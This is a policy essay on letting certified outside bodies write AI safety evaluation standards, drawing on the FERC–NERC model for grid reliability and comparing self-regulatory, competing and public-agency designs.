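# Certifying outside bodies to set AI safety evaluation standards, and how far regulators should defer to them

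## What an AI evaluation standard is, and why a regulator might let others write it

An AI evaluation standard is a written rule for testing an AI system's dangerous capabilities, or the safeguards meant to contain them. It specifies how to run the test, what the tester must report, and which results count as a problem. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, already run such tests before release, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. A government that wants common rules may not have the staff to write them, and the models change faster than most agencies can finish a rulemaking. The regulator could instead certify an outside body, which means formally finding it fit to write the standards, and then rely on its work to a stated degree. The United States has done this for the reliability of its electricity grid under a 2005 statute. Whether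 it would work for AI depends a good deal on what the regulator hands over.

### What a standard has to settle

A test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, for example, measures uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. Whoever writes the rule for that test has to decide who counts as a novice, what the novice would have had without the model, whether the safeguards are on, how big the test is, what the developer publishes, and what result requires someone to act.

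Amazon has published an unusually complete worked example. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested a pre-release model with 527 recruits across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. A biology novice was someone who had taken at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science but had not completed a degree in the field. One group planned an attack on paper with the model's help, while another had only ordinary internet search. A crossover group planned without the model one day and revised with it the next. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

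Under a threshold set in advance, the model's help counted as material if some score rose by a statistically significant amount (at the 5% level, corrected for the number of comparisons) and by at least a tenth of the scale's range (one point on an eleven-point scale), both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The model's help met that threshold for radiological weapons but not for biology, so Amazon added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content filter, tested again, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about feasibility.

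The same study also measured how often experts rated the model's instruction as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The threshold was 10%, and all four domains exceeded it, with biology at 19%. So a standard based on quality of instruction would have flagged biology, while one based on material uplift would have cleared it, even though the model and the plans were the same. Whoever chooses the trigger largely determines the result, which is the main reason to care who writes the standard.

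The choice of baseline and the size of the test matter nearly as much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes a biological uplift trial with 20 participants. It compared Beam with Kimi K3, a model already in circulation, whereas Amazon compared its model with internet search. Comparing against an existing model is a defensible way to assess the extra risk of one more release, but it means the baseline rises with each new model. The report acknowledges that the trial was not statistically significant and had a large outlier, yet it concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A trial of 20 people can't support that conclusion, because a finding of no difference may only mean that the trial was too small to detect one. A standard with a minimum sample size would have ruled out the inference.

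A standard also has to state whether it is testing a model's safeguards or the underlying model's capability. A model with its filters on may score low because the filters work or because it doesn't know the biology, and the score alone doesn't show which. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the plan for an expert group convened by the non-profit NTI and Concordia AI, says that a safeguard test is evidence about the controls in the tested configuration, not evidence that the underlying model lacks the capability. Judging the safeguards themselves is even harder. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to tell whether they are effective. It recommends separate results for each major deployment, since a developer may offer one model with different controls on different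 platforms.

Most of the drafting so far has been on reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. The criteria include the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the result, and the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability. In the sample text, a developer registers beforehand that a score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence against expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, and that anything higher calls for more testing. Because STREAM covers only disclosure, a report can meet every criterion while describing a badly flawed test, as McCaslin and colleagues say.

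### Five jobs that go by one name

Talk of "AI auditing" tends to run together five jobs that different organizations can do.

1. Writing the standard: deciding what the pathogen test consists of and where its trigger lies.
2. Approving it: giving the text official standing, which takes a public authority.
3. Qualifying evaluators: deciding which organizations are competent and independent enough to run the test.
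4. Testing systems: running it on a particular model and reporting what happened.
5. Enforcing: making a developer fix, delay or withdraw a model that fails, or penalizing one that skipped the test.

In the Amazon study, the developer wrote the rule with outside experts, organized the testing, and decided what to do about the result. This is the normal arrangement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the laboratories with investing more in safety than any law required, but objects that they define safety, measure themselves against their own definition, and interpret the outcome, and that no institution can compel a change.

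Other organizations take on only part of the work. NTI's group will write voluntary guidance but won't conduct or certify evaluations of individual models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a United States government office, drafts guidance and tests models but can't enforce anything. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes California's two new laws of 2026, which deal with the evaluators. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creates a registry.

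Keeping the jobs apart matters because doing one well does not make up for doing another badly. For example, an honest, competent evaluator can apply a weak standard correctly and still pass an unsafe system.

### Who writes the standards now

As of the end of 2026, many organizations write about how to evaluate AI, but very little of what they write binds frontier developers.

In the United States, the main public body writing these standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which houses CAISI. Its draft guide NIST AI 800-2, released for comment in January 2026, covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the practices as voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally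 required to listen to CAISI. The White House also has a voluntary testing framework. It finalized the text in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

Britain's AI Security Institute published technical guidance on gaps in frontier AI evaluation in October (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). It too lacks direct regulatory powers. Government institutes also write guidance together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover safeguard testing, tests of AI agents, or how to interpret results.

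The traditional standards organizations work more slowly and on broader subjects. The international bodies ISO and IEC run a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, whose standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the subcommittee's membership lists in grading countries on their part in international standardization. The European committees CEN and CENELEC have more influence because European law can give their standards legal effect. Their AI work so far covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, while a separate Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) projected that the high-risk standards would arrive by the fourth quarter of 2026 and argued that both the standards and the Code leave developers considerable discretion.

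Industry and evaluators also write voluntary standards and guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, publishes accounts of what its members do or think sensible. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts the common types of capability test, and its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes which biological results to publish, which to share among trusted experts and which to keep private. On the evaluators' side, former OpenAI staff founded AVERI to set standards for audits of AI models, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

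Much of this writing also does not set the line between a pass and a fail, which decided the Amazon result. The international network excludes interpretation of results, STREAM covers disclosure, and NTI's group will not make release decisions. Developers mostly still set that line themselves.

There is little binding law elsewhere either. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded the relevant rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and so exclude the United States and China. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost every public evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

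### Reasons to use an outside body, and reasons not to

The strongest reason to let others write the standard is their expertise. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Amazon's study needed dozens of specialists, including experts in weapons-related science, terrorism and policing. Governments already pay outside organizations for this knowledge. The European Commission's AI Office chose a consortium that includes the biosecurity organization SecureBio (2026) to develop biological threat evaluations, and CAISI had earlier given SecureBio a contract.

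Pay is another reason to let an outside body write the standards. The people who can write these tests can also work for AI companies, on terms a civil service rarely matches. Collin Burns gave up equity in Anthropic to run CAISI, and officials pushed him out four days into the job, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An outside body could offer better salaries and some distance from that sort of politics. But a government can apparently get a fair amount of in-house expertise if it pays for it. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and Britain's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

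Speed is a weaker reason to let outside bodies write AI standards than it first appears. The standards need frequent revision, and Gupta and colleagues expect their own scoring rules and thresholds to need recalibration as models improve. A private body can make such revisions without a full government rulemaking. But the European Union asked outside committees to write its standards for high-risk AI, and those standards were still unfinished more than a year after the AI Act of 2024. Moving the drafting outside government avoids the delay of rulemaking but may well add other delays, above all because members with opposed interests have to agree.

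The last argument for letting outside bodies write the standard is that they can charge the industry instead of depending on a yearly appropriation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money for outside assessments, because philanthropy has been too small and unpredictable to support them. The proposal is about testing, but the same fund could pay for drafting standards.

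Industry money also creates a conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the two evaluator laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement with bond rating before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Both were talking about evaluators, so the evidence may not apply to standards bodies. If anything, the stakes are higher for standards bodies, because a captured one can move the trigger for every developer at once, while a captured evaluator spoils the results only for its own clients. Pooled funding, which Siegel-Singh favors and Anthropic has endorsed, stops a company from rewarding a particular evaluator, but it does less to address an industry's collective preference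 for an easy test.

The other objection is accountability. Voters can remove a government and citizens can demand an agency's records, but they can do neither with a private association. NTI's group meets by invitation, doesn't publish its membership list, and bars participants from attributing remarks. Those rules are reasonable for specialists discussing bioweapons tests, but would be very hard to defend in a body whose standards bind companies. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Government authorship doesn't guarantee openness either, since the White House framework is unpublished.

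### Three relations called deference

A regulator that uses an outside body has to decide how far to trust it, and this trust is usually called deference. Lawyers also use the word for two other relations, and arguments about AI standards go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

Suppose a certified body writes the pathogen test and sets the trigger at a tenth of the scale. The regulator must then decide whether to approve the standard, and how far to defer to the standards body in doing so. It could redo the analysis from scratch. It could give the body's technical judgment due weight, which means taking it seriously without being bound by it. Or it could presume the body is right until someone produces enough evidence to the contrary.

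Suppose a developer then passes the test, but somebody still uses its model in an attack. Lawmakers or courts must decide what legal effect passing has. It might be one fact among many in a lawsuit, create a presumption that the developer met its legal duty, or qualify the developer for a safe harbor, which shields it from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. Here the deference is to a developer that complied with the standard, and it can be substantial even if the regulator checked every line of that standard.

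Finally, someone sues the regulator for approving the standard, perhaps a victims' group that finds the trigger too lax or a developer that finds it too strict. Judges then decide how far to defer to the regulator, that is, how closely to re-examine its reasoning. Neither the regulator nor the standards body controls that decision.

Each of these can be strong or weak independently of the others. A demanding review by the regulator followed by firm protection for developers is a coherent design, because the protection rests on an actual check. The danger is generous deference in all three places. A private committee's guess about one point on an eleven-point scale could then become an official standard, and later a company's defense in court, without anyone outside the committee checking whether the guess was any good.

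## How the United States electricity regulator does it

A private non-profit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the engineering rules that keep the grid running. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that oversees interstate electricity transmission, certified NERC for the job and reviews every standard it proposes. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but it can't rewrite one. Congress set up this arrangement in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. § 824o).

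### Voluntary standards before 2005

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario. For almost four decades they followed its standards voluntarily. A utility that broke one might hear complaints from its neighbors, but NERC couldn't fine it.

On August 14, 2003, power lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. A software fault had disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room, so its operators did not realize how serious the problem was until it was too late to contain it. About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found several violations of NERC's standards, and its first recommendation was to make such standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

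The grid therefore already had a standards body and many written standards, but nobody had the power to enforce them. AI is in a worse position because it has few written standards that set a pass mark.

### Certifying one organization

Under subsection (c), anyone may apply for certification, but FERC may certify only one "Electric Reliability Organization", the legal name for the standards body. The applicant must satisfy FERC on six points:

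- It can develop and enforce standards that provide an adequate level of reliability.
- Its rules keep it independent of the grid's users, owners and operators, while giving stakeholders fair representation in choosing directors and balanced decision-making in its committees.
- It spreads its dues and fees equitably among end users, the people and businesses that consume the electricity.
- Its procedures for penalizing violations are fair and impartial.
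- It provides public notice, a chance to comment, due process, openness and a balance of interests when it develops standards.
- It will take steps to gain recognition in Canada and Mexico.

Only the ability test concerns competence, and Congress did not define "adequate". The other tests concern how the organization governs itself, which FERC can check by reading its rules, but predicting whether an organization will write good standards is much harder.

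To pass the independence test, a standards body must involve the industry without being controlled by it. Most engineers who understand the grid work for companies that own or operate it. A body that excluded them would know too little, but if they controlled it, they would be writing rules for their own employers. NERC lets the industry take part in its committees and ballots, and an independent board oversees both.

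The fee rule also helps. Consumers ultimately pay for NERC under a system that FERC approves, so a utility can't cut NERC's income when it dislikes a standard. Consumers can still object to their share. Alcoa, an aluminum company that uses a very large amount of electricity, challenged the decision to base fees on consumption, but a federal appeals court ruled for FERC in 2009.

Congress gave FERC 180 days to write the certification rules. FERC issued them as Order 672 on February 3, 2006, one day before the deadline. It certified NERC on July 20, 2006, according to a presentation by NERC (2026).

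Congress specified that neither NERC nor any regional entity with delegated enforcement powers is a department, agency or instrumentality of the United States. But FERC has a good deal of control over how NERC runs itself. Under subsection (f), NERC must file every change to its own rules with FERC for approval. FERC may also propose changes to those rules and put them into effect after public comment, which it cannot do with the text of a reliability standard.

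### Delegating work to regional entities

NERC can delegate to a regional entity the authority to propose standards to NERC and to enforce standards that FERC has approved. Under subsection (e)(4), the regional entity must meet much the same tests as NERC, except that a balanced board of stakeholders may govern it instead of an independent board. The delegation agreement must also promote effective and efficient administration, and FERC may modify it. A regional entity can't put a standard into effect by itself. It sends its proposal to NERC, and if NERC agrees, NERC files the proposal with FERC.

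There are six regional entities today, and whether one covers a whole interconnection matters a great deal under the statute. An interconnection is an area whose power system runs in synchrony, so a failure in one part may make it harder for operators elsewhere in it to keep their equipment running reliably. The three main ones in the mainland United States are the Eastern, the Western, and one that covers most of Texas. Only a few links join them, mostly carrying direct current, which keeps most disturbances from spreading between them.

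The Western Electricity Coordinating Council covers the Western Interconnection, and Texas RE covers the Texas one. The other four regional entities divide up the Eastern Interconnection.

If the entity for the Southeast proposed a weak rule for recovering from the loss of a large power plant, problems could spread north to utilities that had no say in the rule. If the Western council proposed the same rule, nearly everyone exposed to the risk would be inside its own territory. An entity that covers a whole interconnection sees the entire physical system and has much less opportunity to push risk onto outsiders. That is a sensible reason to trust it more, though it doesn't show that its engineering is right. To justify greater trust on the same grounds, an AI regulator would need a boundary that contains risk about as well.

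Congress wrote that extra trust into the delegation process. When NERC proposes to delegate work to an entity that covers a whole interconnection, both NERC and FERC must presume that the delegation promotes effective and efficient administration and that FERC should approve it. Evidence to the contrary can rebut this presumption. The other four entities get no such presumption and must show that delegating to them meets the same standard.

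Delegation matters most for enforcement. NERC, or a regional entity acting under its authority, may penalize a company after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It must then file the penalty and the case record with FERC. The penalty can't take effect until the 31st day after that filing, and the company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review. Asking for a review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders it. FERC can also investigate and penalize a company without waiting for NERC, and it can act against NERC or a regional entity that disobeys its orders. An AI regulator would especially want this last power, because withdrawing certification from the only standards body is so drastic that the threat may not be believable.

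### Reviewing a standard

NERC must file each new or changed standard with FERC, and no standard binds anyone until FERC approves it. Under subsection (d)(2), FERC may approve one if it finds the standard "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". Regulators have long used similar language for electricity prices. A standard would be unduly discriminatory if, for example, it required independent power producers to install expensive equipment but exempted a utility's own plants without a good engineering reason.

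When FERC makes this finding, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of the standard. It must do the same for a regional entity that covers a whole interconnection, if the standard is to apply there. Due weight is weaker than a presumption, so FERC still has to decide for itself whether the standard passes. Congress didn't say how much weight is due, and lawyers and utilities have argued about it ever since.

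FERC may not defer to NERC at all on competition. The statute doesn't include a reason, but a plausible one is that NERC's expertise is in grid reliability, not markets, and many of the companies that vote on its standards compete with one another. A requirement that looks purely technical might cost a large utility little but drive a small rival out of business. Large AI developers could similarly back a test that only they can afford to run.

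If FERC disapproves any part of a standard, it must remand the standard, or send it back, to NERC for further consideration. FERC can explain what is wrong, but NERC has to do the redrafting. This leaves the engineering to engineers, but it also means that a dangerous gap can stay open while a standard goes back and forth, especially as subsection (d) sets no deadline for FERC's decision or for NERC's reply to a remand.

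FERC can only remand a standard that NERC has filed. When NERC hasn't filed one, subsection (d)(5) lets FERC order it to submit a new or modified standard that addresses "a specific matter". FERC can do this on its own initiative or after a complaint, and has used the power for physical attacks on substations and extreme cold, among other things. Its regulations also allow it to set a deadline, but NERC still proposes the solution.

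The statute also bars reliability standards from requiring anyone to build new power plants or transmission lines, and from covering the local wires that deliver power to homes. States keep their authority over the safety and reliability of electric service as long as they do nothing inconsistent with a reliability standard. New York alone may set rules that make service more reliable within the state, as long as they don't reduce reliability elsewhere.

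### Who has to presume what

Section 215 contains two rebuttable presumptions, which bind different institutions on different questions. They are easy to confuse with each other and with due weight.

| Subsection | Who is bound | What they owe | On what question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d)(2) | FERC | Due weight | The technical content of a standard that NERC proposes |
| (d)(2) | FERC | Due weight | The technical expertise of an interconnection-wide regional entity, for a standard that applies in its interconnection |
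| (d)(2) | FERC | No deference | A standard's effect on competition |
| (d)(3) | NERC only | Rebuttable presumption | Whether a standard that an interconnection-wide regional entity proposes for its whole interconnection is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest |
| (e)(4) | NERC and FERC | Rebuttable presumption | Whether delegating work to an interconnection-wide regional entity promotes effective and efficient administration, and should go ahead |

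If the Western council drafts a standard for the whole Western Interconnection, NERC must presume the draft is acceptable and needs evidence against it to refuse it. This presumption applies only to NERC's review. Once NERC files the draft, FERC makes its own finding, giving due weight to the technical expertise of both organizations but none to their views on competition. If the entity for the Southeast drafts a standard, NERC does not have to presume it is acceptable, and FERC does not have to give the entity's expertise special weight.

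So FERC never has to presume that a standard is reasonable, whoever wrote it. The only presumption that binds FERC is about whether to delegate work. The statute does require one private body to presume that another's standard is reasonable, but FERC then makes its own finding. The grid is therefore not a precedent for a government agency presuming that its standards body got the substance right.

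Another, weaker provision allows FERC to defer to regional advisory bodies but doesn't require it to. If enough states in a region ask, FERC must set up a body whose members the governors appoint. If that body covers a whole interconnection, FERC "may give deference" to its advice, including on whether a proposed standard is just and reasonable.

### Orders 672 and 693

"Just and reasonable" does not tell an engineer what to write. In Order 672, FERC set out the factors it would consider.

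Several criteria concern whether a company could follow the standard and an auditor could check it. A standard should aim at a specific reliability goal and contain a technically sound way of reaching it. It should apply only to users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, and clearly specify who must do what. It should also include an objective measure of compliance, make the consequences of a violation clear, and allow a reasonable time to comply.

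Other factors concern how demanding the standard is. FERC did not insist on the best possible practice regardless of cost, and it allowed NERC to consider the burden on small companies. But it warned that it would not accept a "lowest common denominator" standard, one so weak that everybody already meets it. An industry that votes on its own rules risks producing such a standard, and listing this factor gave FERC a stated ground for remanding one.

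FERC also said it would consider whether the process was open and fair, whether the standard harmed competition more than reliability required, and how the standard balanced reliability against other public interests. It preferred a single standard for all of North America, but a region could depart from it if the regional standard was stricter or because the region's power system was physically different.

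FERC treated the factors as considerations to weigh together, so two careful reviewers could still disagree about a particular standard. However, the factors limit the disagreement to fairly definite points. For example, Amazon's threshold of a tenth of the scale would do well on objective measurement, but someone would still have to defend it as technically sound.

FERC first applied the factors on a large scale in Order 693, issued in March 2007. NERC had submitted 107 standards, mostly adapted from its old voluntary ones. FERC approved 83 and ordered changes to 56 of those. It left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information.

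Remanding the 56 standards that needed changes would have left the grid with no mandatory rules on those subjects while NERC redrafted them. FERC avoided this gap, the main weakness of remand, by making the flawed versions binding and ordering improvements at the same time under subsection (d)(5). The first standards became enforceable in June 2007, less than two years after the Act. That speed was possible because NERC had so much text ready to submit. More than half of the approved standards needed changes, which suggests that FERC was reading them closely and that decades of voluntary practice had left a lot to fix.

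### The 2026 order on data centers

A current case involving data centers, where companies train and run AI models, illustrates nearly every part of the system. Data centers protect their equipment by disconnecting from the grid when the voltage dips. When many disconnect at once, demand drops sharply while power plants are still producing for it, and frequency and voltage can swing.

On July 10, 2024, a fault on one transmission line led to six more in quick succession, and about 1,500 megawatts of data center load dropped off the eastern grid almost simultaneously. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) also describes a NERC review of 26 disturbances in Texas, where the power consumption of cryptocurrency mines could fall by 17% to 95% within milliseconds of an ordinary line fault.

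NERC began with measures that did not require a new standard. It set up a task force in August 2024, issued an alert in September 2025, and followed it in May 2026 with a more urgent alert that directed companies already under its rules to take seven actions. In March 2026 it told FERC that it would write standards for "computational loads" and file them by the end of the year. The term covers power demand from servers, storage and networking hardware, so it includes both AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines.

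On July 16, 2026, all five commissioners voted to make that schedule compulsory. The order, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), gives NERC three tasks:

1. File one or more standards on computational loads by December 31, 2026, under subsection (d)(5).
2. Revise NERC's own rules so that it can register the companies responsible for these loads, which FERC expects by the same date, under subsection (f).
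3. File a plan by March 1, 2027 for the standards that will follow.

Registration matters because a standard must specify who has to follow it. Before the order, regulators had mostly treated data centers as ordinary customers, and the mandatory rules applied to generators and transmission owners. The order left NERC to decide how large a data center must be to require registration, and what registered data centers must do.

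FERC cited the unprecedented growth in demand from data centers and the need for more certainty than a voluntary timeline provides. It took the plan, the deadline and most of its evidence from NERC's own reports. So the order is good evidence that FERC can hold a willing standards body to its commitments, but much weaker evidence of how FERC would fare against a body that didn't want to act or hadn't noticed the problem.

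Six days later, on July 22, data centers in Northern Virginia tripped offline in what the regional grid operator, PJM, called the largest such event in its history. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts the lost load at 3.8 gigawatts, about two and a half times the 2024 loss. According to *NERC Computational Load Registration*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, PJM recovered its balance within nine minutes (NERC's standard allows thirty) and reported no significant effect on reliability.

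On August 19 NERC posted drafts of three new standards, which cover interconnection studies and modeling data, operational data and communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring (NERC, 2026). It also proposed changes to two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid. In a separate notice, NERC proposed two new kinds of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator (NERC, 2026). The public had 30 days to comment on both packages, although NERC had earlier planned to allow 45 days for the standards.

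In April, NERC proposed registering sites with at least 20 megawatts of load connected at 60 kilovolts or more, as Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* describes. After the first round of comments, it raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, which leaves out more data centers. There may be a good technical reason for the change, since 100 kilovolts is also the general cutoff in NERC's definition of the bulk electric system. FERC's order did not decide where the threshold should fall, so it gives FERC nothing to compare the new one with. Because the registration criteria are part of NERC's rules, FERC could propose a different threshold itself under subsection (f), whereas if it disliked a technical requirement in one of the standards, it could only send the standard back.

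The industry then had to vote. Ampyx Cyber notes that companies had to join the ballot pool by September 3 to vote when balloting began on September 9. A data center operator new to NERC's procedures had about two weeks after the drafts were posted to learn of the deadline and sign up, which was short notice for a company that had never been under these rules. Meanwhile, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, had written to industry chiefs urging them to get the proposals approved on the first ballot.

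The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. They still needed approval from NERC's board and then from FERC (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, more than a month ahead of the deadline. PJM filed a separate proposal the same month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). As of the start of December 2026, NERC has done the first part of what FERC ordered, but the standards are not yet binding.

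FERC now has to judge these standards as it would any others, giving due weight to NERC's engineering judgment but not deferring to it on competition. The review could be slow. NERC filed a cybersecurity standard in December 2024, and FERC's approval appeared in the Federal Register (2026) fifteen months later. Standards on large subjects also arrive in batches. In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for solar, wind and battery plants in three batches, and NERC filed the second in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2026).

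The timing is probably the most sobering part of this model for anyone hoping to apply it to AI. Once FERC set a deadline, NERC took about four months to go from order to filing, which is fast for any rulemaking. But by then more than two years had passed since the 2024 disturbance, even though NERC was a certified body with two decades of experience and FERC agreed with it about the danger.

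## Choosing the kind of body: one industry organization, several competing ones, or a public agency

When Congress made grid standards mandatory in 2005, NERC already existed and had decades of voluntary standards to submit. AI has no organization in that position, so a regulator would have to choose what kind of body to certify or set the standards itself.

The American proposals fall into three groups. Some would put every frontier developer under one self-regulatory organization (SRO). An SRO is a private body, usually funded by the industry it regulates, that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Others would license several private bodies and let developers choose among them. The rest would have a public agency test the models, and sometimes write the standards too.

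### One organization for the whole industry

Most people who propose a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI are thinking of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and penalizes violations. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

Christopher Covino took the power grid as his model instead, in an article for the think tank CEPA. He wrote it after industry opposition had forced large changes to SB 1047, a California bill that originally proposed a new state division to write standards for AI developers. Covino thought Congress would block anything similar but might accept an industry body under government oversight, and that the Frontier Model Forum could grow into one. His argument is mostly about what could become law. He concedes that the grid's self-regulation took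 decades to evolve, which seriously weakens his case because the AI industry has so few written thresholds for passing a safety evaluation.

The idea spread quickly in 2026. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) recounts that he proposed a self-regulatory organization in April, and that Google published a white paper in June which adopted FINRA's structure and called the new body a "FARO". On July 14, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis published an essay with a similar plan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

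Within days, news broke that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's plan. The companies had a reason to want a regulator. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newest models, and the White House had pressed OpenAI to change a release, both without a settled procedure.

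Thomas gives the fullest account of how such a body would work. Any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations, a measure of the computation used in training, would have to join. Only a handful of models now on the market reach that level. Thomas admits that computation is an imprecise stand-in for capability and expects a capability test to replace it. He would have the supervising agency control the threshold, because members would otherwise set it to their own advantage. Grid regulation is looser on this point. NERC drafts its own registration thresholds, and it raised the one for data centers after companies commented.

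Thomas considers the SEC as the supervisor because it has unmatched experience with SROs, but it can't evaluate a model for biological or cyber threats. He prefers to split CAISI. The part that evaluates frontier models would become the supervisor, inside the Commerce Department but outside NIST, while most of CAISI's standards work would stay at NIST.

Thomas's design differs most from the grid's in rulemaking. If the supervisor wanted a rule for the pathogen test, it could order the SRO to propose one by a deadline, as FERC can. If the SRO proposed a trigger so high that no model would ever reach it, the supervisor could write its own rule, much as the SEC can amend FINRA's. FERC lacks this power, a weakness that Thomas's design would fix. He expects the SRO to propose adequate rules mainly because of this threat, since developers would rather draft a rule themselves than have the supervisor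 impose one.

The SRO would also test models, including those a developer uses only internally, and audit how developers train and monitor them. A developer could contest a finding before the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor. The supervisor could also punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules.

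Thomas proposes paying for all this with a levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by Congress. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to cut off the SRO's income. The levy may reduce developers' influence less than he hopes, since Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

### Several licensed bodies in competition

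Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can deliver them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would give the regulators a reason a monopoly lacks to look for cheaper and better methods.

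In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. The government could authorize any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball wants to try several approaches to governance because, in his view, nobody yet knows which is best.

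That is a good argument in a field with so little settled science. If a single SRO chose internet search as the baseline for the pathogen test, nobody would learn what a different baseline would have shown. Two bodies with different tests would at least produce results to compare.

Ball also thinks the law should regulate companies instead of individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared did not cover them. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 combines the two approaches. It would cover companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company-level rule is harder to evade by retraining a model, but a small firm with a dangerous model could fall outside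 it.

Competition between bodies could lead to a race to the bottom. Developers would tend to choose the most lenient body, and the others would have to relax their tests or lose customers. Ball responds that the government could revoke a body's license. This threat is more believable than it would be against a monopoly like NERC, because developers could move to another body.

But revocation only works if the government can tell that a body is lax before a disaster happens. Attacks that kill large numbers of people are rare, so a careless body and a careful one could have the same clean record for years. To tell them apart, the government would have to test some of the same models itself, which would require building much of a public testing office.

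The market would also be very small. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. With three bodies sharing five customers, a body could lose half its business if one lab left, and would therefore find it hard to fail any lab.

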